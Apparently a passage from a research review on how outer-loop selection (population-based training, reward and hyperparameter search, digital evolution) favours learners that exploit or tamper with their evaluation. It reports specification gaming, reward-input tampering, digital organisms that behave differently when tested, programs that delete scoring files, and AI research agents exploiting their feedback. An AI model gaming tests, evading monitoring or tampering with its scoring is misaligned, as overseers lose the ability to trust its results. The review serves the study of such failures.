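If the interest is negative, loyalty falls. The first rule changes who visits, and the second changes what they like. The changes reinforce themselves, and after a few hundred steps a single type of reader usually makes up almost the whole audience. This happens without any outer loop, so the experiment can only test whether an outer loop makes the change in audience faster or larger.

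The researchers gave each recommender its own readers and ran 20 trials with PBT and 20 without. PBT had no settings to tune here, so it only copied the weights of accurate recommenders over those of inaccurate ones. Accuracy rose faster with PBT. The audience and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more in total.

A recommender might change its readers more simply because it is more accurate, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those trained with PBT changed their readers less than the others did when accuracy was below about 60%, and more when it was above that. They infer that only fairly strong recommenders can take advantage of the incentive that PBT reveals. Comparing at equal accuracy does not entirely remove the confound, because a narrower audience itself raises accuracy.

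Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Their safe score reduced the drift while PBT kept running, so at least part of the extra drift must have come from the ranking.

In this experiment, the closest to a real product, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift under PBT, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. As the audiences diverge, a recommender that suits one performs badly with another, so swapping it between audiences no longer measures its skill fairly. The main findings held across other settings as long as the initial audience was fairly even and readers left or joined faster than their interests changed.

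### What kind of learner the outer loop selects

All three environments offer the same kind of exploit, which is to change later data. None of the learners could tamper with the evaluation by altering a reward function, editing a test or falsifying a log. Outer selection would favor tampering under the same conditions, but these experiments don't address whether learners would discover it by chance often enough for selection to act on it. The models are also tiny. One policy is a single number, one predictor is two numbers, and the recommender has one layer of 100 hidden units.

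Researchers disagree about what this kind of selection would produce in a more capable learner. On one view, the outer loop keeps whatever behaviors went with high scores in the past, and the learner repeats them. This may look farsighted even if the learner has no plan to raise the score. On the other view, a learner that predicts the effects of its actions would eventually outcompete one that doesn't, because it can respond to a new situation at once, while a learner without foresight scores poorly until selection corrects it, so an outer loop that runs long enough would select agents that aim at the outer score.

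Those who hold the first view reply that planning is worthwhile only if the planner estimates value accurately, even for the unusual actions that look best to it, and if the benefit justifies the computation. They doubt that complicated environments meet these conditions. Their opponents answer that planning systems already outperform purely reactive ones in games such as Go, and that an outer loop can train a planner as easily as anything else.

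The unit tests can't distinguish a habit from planning. A policy that consists of one probability can't represent a prediction, so its cooperation is only a repeated behavior. A more informative experiment would select capable learners and then change the payoffs so that the exploit no longer helped. A planner that knew of the change would stop using the exploit immediately, while a learner that had only acquired a habit would continue until training or selection removed it.

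The two kinds of learner also need different safeguards. Closing a loophole is enough to make a habit of exploiting it useless, but a learner that aims at the score would look for another.

### Rewards chosen by an outer search

In the experiments so far, the outer loop selected learners. It can also select the reward that learners train on, as Eureka does. The theory behind such searches is the optimal-reward framework of Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg. In this framework, evolution would give an agent the reward function that leads to the highest fitness, averaged over the environments the agent may face.

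This optimal reward can differ from fitness because a real agent has limited time and ability. If a task gives a reward only at the end, an agent may learn it sooner when it is also rewarded for an earlier step, such as finding a key. Similarly, an animal that finds relief from hunger rewarding is more likely to survive and reproduce, even though eating is not reproduction. Researchers call such additional rewards intrinsic.

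*Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used PBT in this way. In one of its games, five agents collect apples, which grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. Cleaning earns nothing. When PBT ranked 50 agents by their own returns, the total reward settled at zero. When the agents met at random, giving each one its own evolving intrinsic reward did not help either.

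Wang and colleagues then gave all five players in a game the same intrinsic reward function, a small neural network. They still selected policies by individual return but selected the reward networks by the whole group's return. The groups now did about as well as groups with a hand-designed intrinsic reward.

The comparison helps explain the prisoner's dilemma results, where the learner that cooperated collected the benefit itself later, so PBT could select for cooperation by ranking learners individually. In the apple game, most of the benefit goes to others, as it does under context swapping. When agents met at random, the outer loop therefore found cooperation only if its score included everyone who benefited. Individual ranking also worked when each agent had its own intrinsic reward and the researchers matched cooperative agents with one another, so that cooperators benefited from each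 other's cleaning.

### A searched reward without an exploit

Wang and colleagues wanted to raise the group's return. A search over rewards can also leave a weakness that never shows up in its score, because the search tests each reward only in the environments it includes. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for a useful intrinsic reward in environments that offered no way to tamper with it, then added a way to do so.

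The agents live in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and other objects. Each agent has four artificial needs, which correspond to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or a box. Every need h starts at 0.5, may grow with time, and falls when the matching event happens. With a weight w for each need, the intrinsic reward at a step is the fall in

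V = the sum of w · h² over the four needs

The search chose a weight, an amount of relief and a growth rate for each need, twelve numbers in all. The rewards over an episode add up to V at the start minus V at the end, so if all the weights are positive, no behavior can earn more in total than the starting value of V.

In the inner loop, agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, for about two million steps on the sum of the task reward and the intrinsic reward. The outer score counted only task success, averaged over all of training, so an intrinsic reward scored well if agents trained with it learned quickly and reliably.

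Two methods searched for rewards on two tasks, and each method tried 120 candidates. One drew candidates at random, while the other, CMA-ES, drew each new batch from a distribution shifted toward earlier successes. Each candidate's score came from three training runs per task. Metoyer then retrained each method's top three candidates ten times per task and chose one winner per method. The search and retraining took 1,560 training runs in total.

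On October 28, 2026, before the first search run, Metoyer published the code, the list of random candidates, the rule for choosing winners and all the main tests in a timestamped public repository, so the results could not influence which comparisons counted as confirmation. Metoyer had also recorded the predictions for an earlier study in advance, but had only private records of the date.

The retraining changed the ranking completely.

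| Method | Search score | Score on fresh runs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES (chosen) | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random search (chosen) | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random search | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random search | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

All three CMA-ES candidates had initially led the random ones but fell behind them in the fresh runs. Their decline fits the usual bias of search winners, whose scores tend to include good luck, but that bias does not explain why the random candidates improved. Metoyer notes that the fresh runs used different random seeds, which may have been easier for some rewards. Metoyer did not test either explanation.

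The chosen rewards were still useful. Metoyer ran each of the following 20 times on each task, including a third task that the search had never used.

| Reward in addition to the task | DoorKey (searched) | UnlockPickup (searched) | KeyCorridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES winner | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Random-search winner | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Bonus for new views | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
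| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

On the new task, the CMA-ES winner beat the other three, as predicted in the registered tests. It did not clearly beat the random-search winner on the tasks used in the search. A hand-designed reward that responded specifically to the key and the locked door scored 0.768 on the new task, higher than all four.

### The reset action

Metoyer next retrained agents on DoorKey with the winning CMA-ES reward function, but made an action that had previously done nothing set all four needs to zero. The agent received the resulting fall in V as a reward. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is tampering with the reward function's input. Taking this action at the start of an episode gives the agent a reward equal to the full starting value of V, which is 0.64 for this reward function. Because that value is positive, the registered rule predicted that learning would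 collapse.

With the reset, the mean score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from all 20 to 4. These agents did worse than those trained on the task reward alone, which had averaged 0.286 with other seeds. The added reward had nearly tripled the score without the reset, but lowered it once the reset let agents satisfy that reward directly.

In the last tenth of training, the agents pressed the reset button on 7.9% of steps, while an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press it on 14.3%. They therefore did not learn to press it constantly. Their choices overall stayed close to random, and the intrinsic reward they collected per episode rose only from 0.592 to 0.637, just under the limit.

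The design of the chosen reward may explain why so little pressing did so much damage. The needs for picking up, dropping and toggling never grow back within an episode, so once a press sets them to zero, finding the key or opening the door no longer earns any reward. An untrained agent has about a 79% chance of pressing the reset at least once in its first ten steps, usually long before it would reach the door. The press therefore removes most of the guidance that made the reward useful.

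Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, had found the same collapse with a hand-designed reward. Agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with a reset action and in 71 of 80 without it. On a version of KeyCorridor, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and in all 20 without it.

That study also showed that abandoning the task did not maximize the agents' own reward. An episode without success can return at most 0.75, however the agent tampers. On each of 200 sampled DoorKey layouts, an agent that pressed the reset once or twice and then solved the task would get at least 1.46. The trained agents typically got about 0.7. An incentive analysis that considered only the best policy would have predicted that the agents would tamper a little and solve the task, so it would have missed that they abandoned it.

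A large enough penalty for each press led agents to solve DoorKey again. They solved it in 1 of 20 runs with no penalty, 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01, and all 20 with a penalty of either 0.1 or 1. Metoyer had predicted that 0.1 would be too small. This fix requires the designer to know about the action that needs penalizing.

### What each loop had met

The two sets of experiments locate the exploit at different levels.

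| | PBT unit tests | Searched reward with a reset |
|---|---|---|
| What the outer loop selects | Learners' weights and learning rates | Twelve numbers that define a reward |
| Did the exploit exist during outer selection? | Yes | No |
| Does inner training reward the exploit? | No, it works against it | Yes |
| Effect on the outer score | Raises it | Lowers it |

In the unit tests, the outer loop could favor the exploit because some learners used it while PBT was ranking them. Metoyer's search never ranked an agent that could press the reset, so it could not select for or against pressing. The reset first became available in the inner loop, where the agents' training went wrong. A proof that the inner loop is indifferent would not have prevented the failure in the unit tests, and a well-chosen outer score did not prevent the one in Metoyer's experiment.

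However, by selecting useful rewards, Metoyer's search probably also made the later reset exploit more attractive. Candidates with a positive weight on picking things up averaged 0.320, compared with 0.106 for those with a negative weight. For toggling, the averages were 0.351 and 0.075. Positive weights on these actions encourage an agent to find keys and open doors, but they also increase the starting value of V, which is the reward for the first press. The random-search winner has a lower starting value, about 0.18, so it would be useful to test whether agents with that reward resist the reset better.

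Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used for the search. That should work for the reset, because agents that tamper fail at the task and the outer score counts only the task. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, the exploit was available throughout and improved the outer score, so exposure made things worse. Adding an exploit to the search is a safeguard only if using it lowers the score the outer loop selects on.

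*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports a larger experiment in which an outer loop repeatedly rewrote the program that directs an AI research agent. The loop selected rewrites using a grade separate from the feedback that guided the agent's own work. The researchers then measured how often agents exploited their feedback when engineering kernels (small, speed-critical programs), a kind of task that the grade did not include. The rate was 55% for the original agent, 39% for a later version, 32% for a still later one, and 39% for an agent designed by people.

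The outer loop thus reduced an exploit it had never measured. Agents that spend their effort on misleading feedback may do worse on a separate grade, which would favor more honest versions, but the experiment does not identify which rewrites caused the change. The experiment is also fairly small, with 38 combinations of kernel and training context, so the decline from 55% to 32% amounts to about nine of them.

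## Hyperparameter search that selects flaws in the measurement

A hyperparameter search usually controls only a few settings and starts every run from fresh weights, so it can't pass on an exploit that one learner found. But it can select settings under which learners find the exploit again, or settings that scored well only by luck.

### A simulated cheetah that cartwheels

Zhang, Rajan and colleagues tuned a learner called PETS on HalfCheetah, a task in the physics simulator MuJoCo (*On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent controls a two-legged "cheetah" and earns reward for moving forward quickly. PETS trains several neural networks to predict how the body will move. A planner then uses these predictions to compare action sequences and starts to carry out the best one. A full run was 300 trials of 1,000 steps each.

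The researchers tuned either three settings that govern how the networks train or five that govern the planner, and left the others at values that an expert had chosen by hand. Settings competed on the average return of the three most recent trials. Four methods did the tuning:

- Random search tried 40 combinations and gave each one a full run.
- Hyperband started many combinations on short runs and continued only the best.
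- PBT compared the learners every five trials and copied the best ones' collected data along with their weights and settings.
- A variant of PBT with backtracking also replaced poor learners with saved copies of earlier good ones.

Automatically tuned settings raised final returns about tenfold over hand-tuned ones. When PBT tuned the network training, its five best learners averaged around 50,000. In the backtracking variant, most learners ran fast in the ordinary way and scored around 10,000 when the researchers tuned the planner.

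The highest scorers cartwheeled continuously instead of running, and built up so much speed that the simulator stopped with a numerical overflow. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues explain in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (2021), their account for a general audience, that a tuned agent can discover how to turn a stumble into a cartwheel and then chain cartwheels together. Stumbling lowers the score at first, so backtracking prevented the discovery by replacing learners that fell with learners that ran well. Ordinary PBT left some learners that fell in place long enough to learn the cartwheel, and then copied them. When PBT copied weights and settings without the data, performance fell by 75% for the network settings and by 25% for the planner settings.

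Lambert and colleagues conclude that researchers had come to treat MuJoCo scores as a substitute for real-world performance, which left the field open to gaming. They also thought the result suggested that existing algorithms had a lot of unused potential.

The cheetah's own reward also counted speed, so the inner loop was rewarded for exploiting the flaw. The search contributed settings that made the learner good enough to find it.

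### A solver that gained speed by giving wrong answers

Programs that do not learn are a better test of what an outer loop can do by itself. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter, 2017) describes an attempt in 2012 to speed up Glucose, a program that decides whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. An automatic search over its settings quickly found a combination that seemed to set a new record on a set of industrial problems. The developers of Glucose found that these settings triggered a bug that made the program declare some solvable formulas unsolvable. The score measured only how fast the program answered.

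Eggensperger and colleagues later reproduced the failure with 12 searches. After 300 to 3,000 seconds of tuning, the searches found settings that appeared faster but sometimes gave wrong answers. When the researchers penalized any setting that produced a wrong answer, the selected settings received the worst possible score.

All three conditions for outer selection held. The settings differed in whether they triggered the bug, the same settings triggered it again, and a wrong answer took less time than a right one. Glucose has no objective that concerns its evaluation, so the outer loop selected the exploit without help from an inner one. Eggensperger and colleagues report that searches tend to find bugs of this kind, because on hard problems a bug often works as a shortcut. If the score doesn't penalize crashes, a search for speed will typically find settings that crash quickly. Some engineers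 run such searches to find bugs.

### The best of many noisy scores

A search can also go wrong when the measurement has no flaw except noise. Suppose that the owner of a news recommender tries many settings, and that every one of them would predict 60% of clicks correctly in the long run. A test on 1,000 clicks has a standard error of about 1.55 percentage points, so some settings will score above 60% and others below. If n independent scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected value of the highest is

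E(highest) = μ + σ · eₙ, where eₙ = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. The integral covers every value x the highest score could take and weights each one by the chance that one score lands there while the other n − 1 fall below. The result grows slowly with n and stays below √(2 ln n).

| Settings tried | eₙ | Expected best score |
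|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 62.4% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 62.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 63.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 65.0% |

On its next 1,000 clicks, the winner would again average 60%, an effect known as the winner's curse.

If the settings' true accuracies also vary, with standard deviation τ, part of the winner's lead is real. That share is τ²/(τ² + σ²), which plays the same role as heritability in breeding. With 20 settings and a τ of one percentage point, the winner appears to be 3.4 points better than average but is actually 1.0 point better. Choosing the winner is still better than choosing at random. In this simple model, trying more settings raises both the real lead and the overstatement.

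A search can make a model worse when it tests every setting on the same data and moves step by step toward better scores. Once the real improvements run out, it can still improve the score by fitting the noise in that data. An early demonstration is Cawley and Talbot (2010), *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They tuned only three settings of a classifier on each of 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 points. The score was the error under four-fold cross-validation, in which each quarter of the data in turn serves as a test for a model trained on the rest. On average this error fell throughout the search. The true error, which they could calculate because they knew how the data were generated, fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

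Cawley and Talbot trace the problem to the variance of the score, and argue that low variance matters at least as much as being unbiased. A score that is wrong by the same amount for every setting still ranks the settings correctly, but high variance can put them in the wrong order even when the score is right on average.

### How large the loss usually is

Schneider and colleagues found no loss from overtuning in most of the tuning runs they reanalyzed, and about 70% of runs lost less than a tenth of the largest improvement the search had achieved. The results varied widely between collections of runs. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half the runs, and over 15% lost more than the whole improvement.

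To find out what drives the differences, they analyzed 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each. Their fitted coefficients imply these changes in the odds that a search overtunes at all:

| Change | Odds of overtuning |
|---|---|
| 1,000 data points instead of 500 | 24% lower |
| 5,000 data points instead of 500 | 47% lower |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of a single split | 25% lower |
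| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 38% lower |
| A flexible tree-based model (CatBoost) instead of a linear one | 5 times as high |

Longer searches overtuned more often, though the effect leveled off. This fits the warning in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) that overtuning may become visible only after a search has tried many settings. Bayesian optimization overtuned slightly more often than random search, but when it did, the relative loss was about a quarter smaller.

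### Scores taken too early

More data can't fix a score that measures performance at the wrong time. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren et al., 2018) shows this in a model of training where expected losses can be calculated exactly, so luck plays no part in the choice of settings. The loss is a 1,000-dimensional bowl, steep in some directions and shallow in others, and the gradients are noisy. A high learning rate makes steady progress along the shallow directions but keeps the weights bouncing in the steep ones. Lowering the rate stops the bouncing and reduces the loss immediately, but progress along the shallow directions then almost stops.

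| How the schedule was chosen | Expected loss after 250 steps |
|---|---|
| Best result at the very next step | 63.86 |
| Best constant learning rate and momentum | 42.19 |
| Best result at step 250 | 4.25 |

Wu and colleagues found the same bias in a small neural network that classified handwritten digits. At step 20,000, the training loss was more than a thousand times as high with a schedule tuned for the loss after 100 steps as with one tuned for step 20,000. The difference in classification errors was less dramatic. In the bowl model, the bias disappears if the gradients have no noise or if all directions are equally steep. But when they removed the noise only from the outer loop's forecasts, the outer loop chose learning rates so high that training became unstable.

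PBT is greedy for the same reason. In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) used PBT to tune an image classifier's learning rate, training 50 networks in parallel. PBT lowered the rate almost from the start. New networks trained from scratch with the schedules it found reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a hand-tuned schedule.

The proposed remedy, FIRE PBT, splits the population into groups. One group competes on current accuracy, as usual. In the other groups, a network's score depends on how quickly a copy of it improves when trained with the next group's settings. This assumes that, of two networks with similar accuracy and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. The resulting schedules reached 76.5% accuracy.

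Doulazmi and colleagues consider that assumption quite strong. Their own remedy, which gives groups different intervals between comparisons, measures long-term performance by waiting for it. When a slow group takes over weights from a faster one, it keeps its own settings, so that greedy settings can't spread. Their results on Walker2D, a simulated walking task, show why the time of measurement matters:

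| Method | Return after 50 million steps | Return after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 3,309 | 7,005 |
| PBT | 3,822 | 3,870 |
| PBT with several intervals | 3,852 | 9,545 |

Population-based training (PBT) looks better than random search at 50 million steps but has barely improved by a billion. Greedy hyperparameter settings are only part of the cause. When Doulazmi and colleagues ran PBT with all settings fixed, it could still fall behind a population whose learners never copied each other, because repeated copying had made the PBT learners too similar.

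By rewarding gains that arrive late, both remedies would presumably also favor exploits that take a long time to pay off.

### How much a few settings can carry

One can plausibly argue that searches over settings are fairly safe because they transmit so little information. Choosing one of n candidates conveys at most log₂ n bits, so a choice among 40 settings conveys at most about 5.3 bits. That is too few to describe how to cartwheel, whereas a network with a million 32-bit weights holds 32 million bits.

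But the search only has to select a setting from which training, or the program itself, will produce the behavior, without having to describe it. If an exploit appears in a fraction p of runs, a search of n runs will include it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 40 runs, this probability is 99% for an exploit that appears in one run in ten, 33% for one in a hundred and 4% for one in a thousand. The limit on information therefore protects against exploits that are rare under every setting the search tries, but not against common ones.

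Single settings can also matter a great deal. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, varied individual settings of three common learning algorithms. In only 7 of 126 cases did the worst value perform within one standard deviation of the best. Some settings switch whole kinds of behavior on or off:

- **The discount factor and other horizons.** Raising a myopic agent's discount factor can reveal every incentive that depends on later rewards, much as longer horizons did in the camera grid. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied only how far ahead the cheetah's planner looked. Learners with a short horizon did well in the first ten trials but never found the faster gaits.
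- **Episode length.** If the outer score is the total reward per episode, a search that can lengthen episodes may raise the score without any improvement in behavior. Longer episodes would also give a slow exploit time to pay off.
- **The random seed.** The seed determines the starting weights and every later random choice. On software that otherwise behaves identically each time, the same seed reproduces the same trained learner, including any exploit it found by luck. Tuning the seed therefore amounts to choosing among trained learners. Eggensperger and colleagues warn that it can overtune even more strongly than testing everything on one fixed seed.

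Some searches are very large. One solver that Eggensperger and colleagues mention has 214 settings with about 10⁸⁶ combinations, far too many to check for bugs. Specifying one combination takes about 286 bits.

### What a fresh test removes

The errors described so far differ in whether testing the winner again would expose them.

| Result | Kind of error | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Overtuning to a small dataset or a single seed | Noise | New data or new seeds |
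| Learning rates that fall too early | A score taken too early | A longer run |
| The cartwheeling cheetah | An exploited flaw | Watching how it moves |
| Glucose's wrong answers | An exploited flaw | Checking the answers independently |
| A solver that misreports its own running time | Tampering, in effect | An outside clock |

Fresh seeds work well against noise. Eggensperger and colleagues tuned a randomized solver on a single problem, so that only the seeds differed between tuning and testing. Searches that used one seed got the best tuning scores, but the advantage disappeared on 1,000 new seeds. Using 10 or 100 seeds for every setting made the search slower but gave better results on new seeds. Starting with few seeds and adding more only for promising settings worked best and was also fast.

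In the recommender example, testing each of the 20 settings on 10,000 clicks instead of 1,000 would raise the winner's real lead from 1.0 to 1.7 points. The best possible lead, with no noise, would be 1.9. Retesting only the winner would give an unbiased estimate of its accuracy but couldn't recover a better setting that the search had rejected. Retesting several finalists can recover one, as it did when the winners of a reward search scored below other finalists on fresh runs.

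More seeds also make comparisons more reliable. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that chose settings on two of six tasks and then judged them on all six with 250 seeds. The conclusions varied more when the settings were chosen using three seeds rather than 100. *Quantity vs. Quality* (2020) explains that when results vary strongly between seeds, the best observed setting may not be the best on average.

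Fresh seeds require only computing time, but fresh data may be scarce. Schneider and colleagues cite an earlier study in which setting aside extra data for the final choice made the chosen models worse, because it left less data for the search. In their own analysis, two other remedies had limited effects. Stopping the search early reduced the relative loss by about a quarter in the runs that overtuned. Splitting the data differently for each setting lowered the odds of overtuning by 23% for one common metric with a single split, but slightly raised them when all conditions were combined.

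A held-out test is also useful only to the extent that it resembles the cases that matter. Eggensperger and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.99 between scores on the tuning and test problems for one solver and set of puzzles. For another solver, whose test set consisted of the problems too hard for the tuning set, the correlation among tuned settings was only 0.15.

Testing on new problems did not expose Glucose's faulty settings, because the test also trusted the program's answers. The cheetah's flaw persisted too, and some new runs with tuned settings overflowed the simulator again. PBT's schedules did not carry over to new runs, and they scored lower than the fixed settings from random search and Hyperband. If settings reliably trigger a flaw, changing the seed does not remove it, and averaging over more seeds only makes the flaw's advantage clearer.

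Neither the cheetah nor Glucose changed the scoring procedure, so neither was a case of tampering. But Eggensperger and colleagues have encountered solvers with bugs that make them report faulty running times, even negative ones. A setting that triggers such a bug improves the score by corrupting the measurement, which meets the definition of tampering even though nothing in the solver is directed at that. In one case the reported times were close to negative infinity, which can keep a search running forever if it uses them unchecked.

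Eggensperger and colleagues advise running each candidate inside a separate program that measures the time, enforces the limits and checks the answers. That program also needs testing. In one published comparison, such a program failed to stop solvers that had exceeded their time limit, and these kept running in the background and slowed the machine for later candidates. When the researchers recreated this fault on five machines, only one machine finished its searches on time.

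## Exploited fitness functions in digital evolution

In digital evolution, a computer copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps the ones that do best, usually as scored by a fitness function. The candidates may be programs, simulated bodies or neural networks. Most learn nothing while they run and contain no model of the test, so if they come to exploit their evaluation, blind variation and selection must be the cause. They also have more ways to exploit it than Glucose had, because evolution can change a whole program and not just its settings.

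*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of unexpected results from the researchers who ran the experiments.

### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

One account comes from Charles Ofria of Michigan State University, who works with Avida, a system that runs a population of digital organisms. These are short strings of commands that copy themselves, occasionally with a mutation. Avida also presents numbers to the organisms. According to the magazine Discover (2005), an organism that processes these numbers in a useful way reproduces faster. The organisms compete for limited computing resources, and the faster replicators become more common without anyone assigning a score.

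Ofria was studying evolution at high mutation rates. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) confirmed that selection at these rates favors the group of related programs with the highest average replication rate, so a slower program can win if mutations do it less harm. To study robustness to mutations by itself, Ofria tried to stop the organisms from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

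Ofria's filter passed mutants that replicated slowly in the test, while competition in the population favored those that replicated fast outside it. If organisms replicated equally fast in both places, the filter would remove every improvement in replication rate before it could spread. But an organism that was slow in the test and fast outside it would pass the filter and still have an advantage in the population.

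Replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms now stopped replicating when they received those inputs. In Discover's version, they stopped processing numbers instead. That would also have been enough, because processing numbers made them faster.

One plausible route to this result begins with a mutation that halts a program when it receives a particular number. If that number is rare outside the test, the mutation does almost no harm. It also passes the filter, because a halted program is not faster than its parent. Later mutations that speed up the program also pass, because the program halts during the test, which hides their effect. As the faster lineage grows, the halting command spreads with it.

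A few commands that respond to an input could produce the organisms' behavior without any understanding of the test. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, nevertheless describes the behavior as an expression of the organisms' understanding.

Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, so that organisms could not recognize the test from its inputs. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now performed only some of the time the tasks that made them replicate faster. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could replicate faster afterward.

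Whether this pays depends on how often the organisms face the test. Suppose that performing a task makes an organism replicate s times as fast, and that it performs the task with probability p. If every organism faced the test in every generation, its expected number of surviving copies, relative to an organism that never performs the task, would be roughly

(1 − p) · (1 + (s − 1) · p)

For a task that doubles the speed, this expression equals 1 − p², so performing the task never gives an advantage. For a task that quadruples the speed, the expression reaches 1.33 when p is one third. But Ofria's system tested organisms only when they mutated. Exact copies of a survivor were not tested, so even a small gain in speed could spread.

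Ofria finally fixed the problem by dropping the separate test. He tracked replication rates along each lineage and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. The filter and the competition now depended on the same behavior, so no organism could replicate slowly for one and quickly for the other. Such tracking is practical in Avida, which records every mutation in every organism. A developer who relied on monitoring released models in this way would learn of a harmful behavior only after it occurred.

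The organisms gamed the filter without tampering with the test or its records. Ofria discovered this pattern by accident, whereas Langlois and Everitt found it with evolution strategies in an environment they had designed to reveal it.

### Program repair that deleted the correct answers

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution. It makes random edits, runs each edited program on a set of tests and breeds from those that pass the most. *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) applied the same idea to the low-level instructions that compilers produce. The mutations only copied, deleted or swapped existing instructions. Each run evolved a population of 40 variants for at most ten generations.

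Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment from another paper that was meant to evolve a program without a bug. The score measured how closely a program's output matched a target output stored in text files. After several generations, many variants suddenly had perfect scores, but the researchers inspected them and found that they were still broken. One variant had deleted the target files, and without them the scoring code gave every variant a perfect score.

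This was tampering, because it destroyed data on which the score depended. Once the files were gone, every variant scored equally well, so selection did not favor the one that deleted them. A single random change was enough to delete them, and afterward the scores no longer distinguished good programs from bad ones. Tampering can therefore stop an outer loop from working even when the loop has not selected for it.

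Schulte and colleagues do not mention the deletion in their paper, but they describe precautions. They ran the variants in a virtual machine, set an eight-second time limit, and left out two programs because the test setup did not sufficiently isolate badly behaved variants. A virtual machine protects the host computer, but it protects the target files only if they are stored outside it.

Selection better explains two other exploits in program repair, because neither altered the test and each raised the score of only the variants that used it. In one, the tests for a faulty sorting program checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counted as in order. In the other, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

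Four of the researchers behind GenProg later reviewed the field in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). They point out that tests describe only part of what a program should do, so some program will always pass them and still be wrong. Researchers now also use separate tests and compare repairs with the ones human developers wrote.

Removing code is not always an exploit. One GenProg repair stopped an attack on a directory server by deleting a faulty loop. This limited certain request tags to 127, but the server defined only 30 of them, so in practice it behaved as it would have with the developers' own repair.

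### Creatures that moved by simulation errors

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that moved their joints. He scored creatures on land by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping they would walk or crawl. At first, tall, rigid creatures won by falling over. This exploited the score, not an error in the physics, and Sims prevented it by letting each creature settle before the timing began.

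Other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics. Sims wanted them to swim, but the simulator's simple method of calculating motion accumulated errors when things moved fast. Creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts gained energy from these errors and swam at unrealistic speeds. In the jumping experiments, some creatures triggered a fault in the collision code by touching two of their own corners together, and the fault threw them into the air.

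Cheney and colleagues later had a similar problem with soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Selection favored bodies with only a few cells. During one long step, the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them back up, and the robots vibrated across the ground. The researchers increased the damping, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

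Sims's creatures exploited flaws in their simulator without changing it. The soft robots came closer to tampering, because a smaller body made the simulator's calculations coarser. But they could do this only through a rule the researchers had written, and they did not alter that rule or the recorded distance.

Such errors are often obvious to anyone who watches the creatures move, and Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch them regularly. An implausibly good score can also be a warning. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with a score that rewarded low mechanical stress. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. The software was creating forces too large for the computer to store, and the simulator recorded them as zero.

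Testing on real hardware avoids simulator errors but not flaws in the score. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell evolved a circuit meant to produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out capacitors, which such circuits usually need for timing. The score rewarded producing any output, matching the target frequency, and keeping a steady rhythm. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was working as a radio receiver, amplifying signals from nearby computers, and these signals happened to be steady during each two-millisecond measurement.

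### A player that crashed its opponents

In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on a board without edges. The programs were scored on wins, and the intended goal was good play. One student entered a neural network he or she had evolved, whose move encoding let it place a mark extremely far from the rest of the game.

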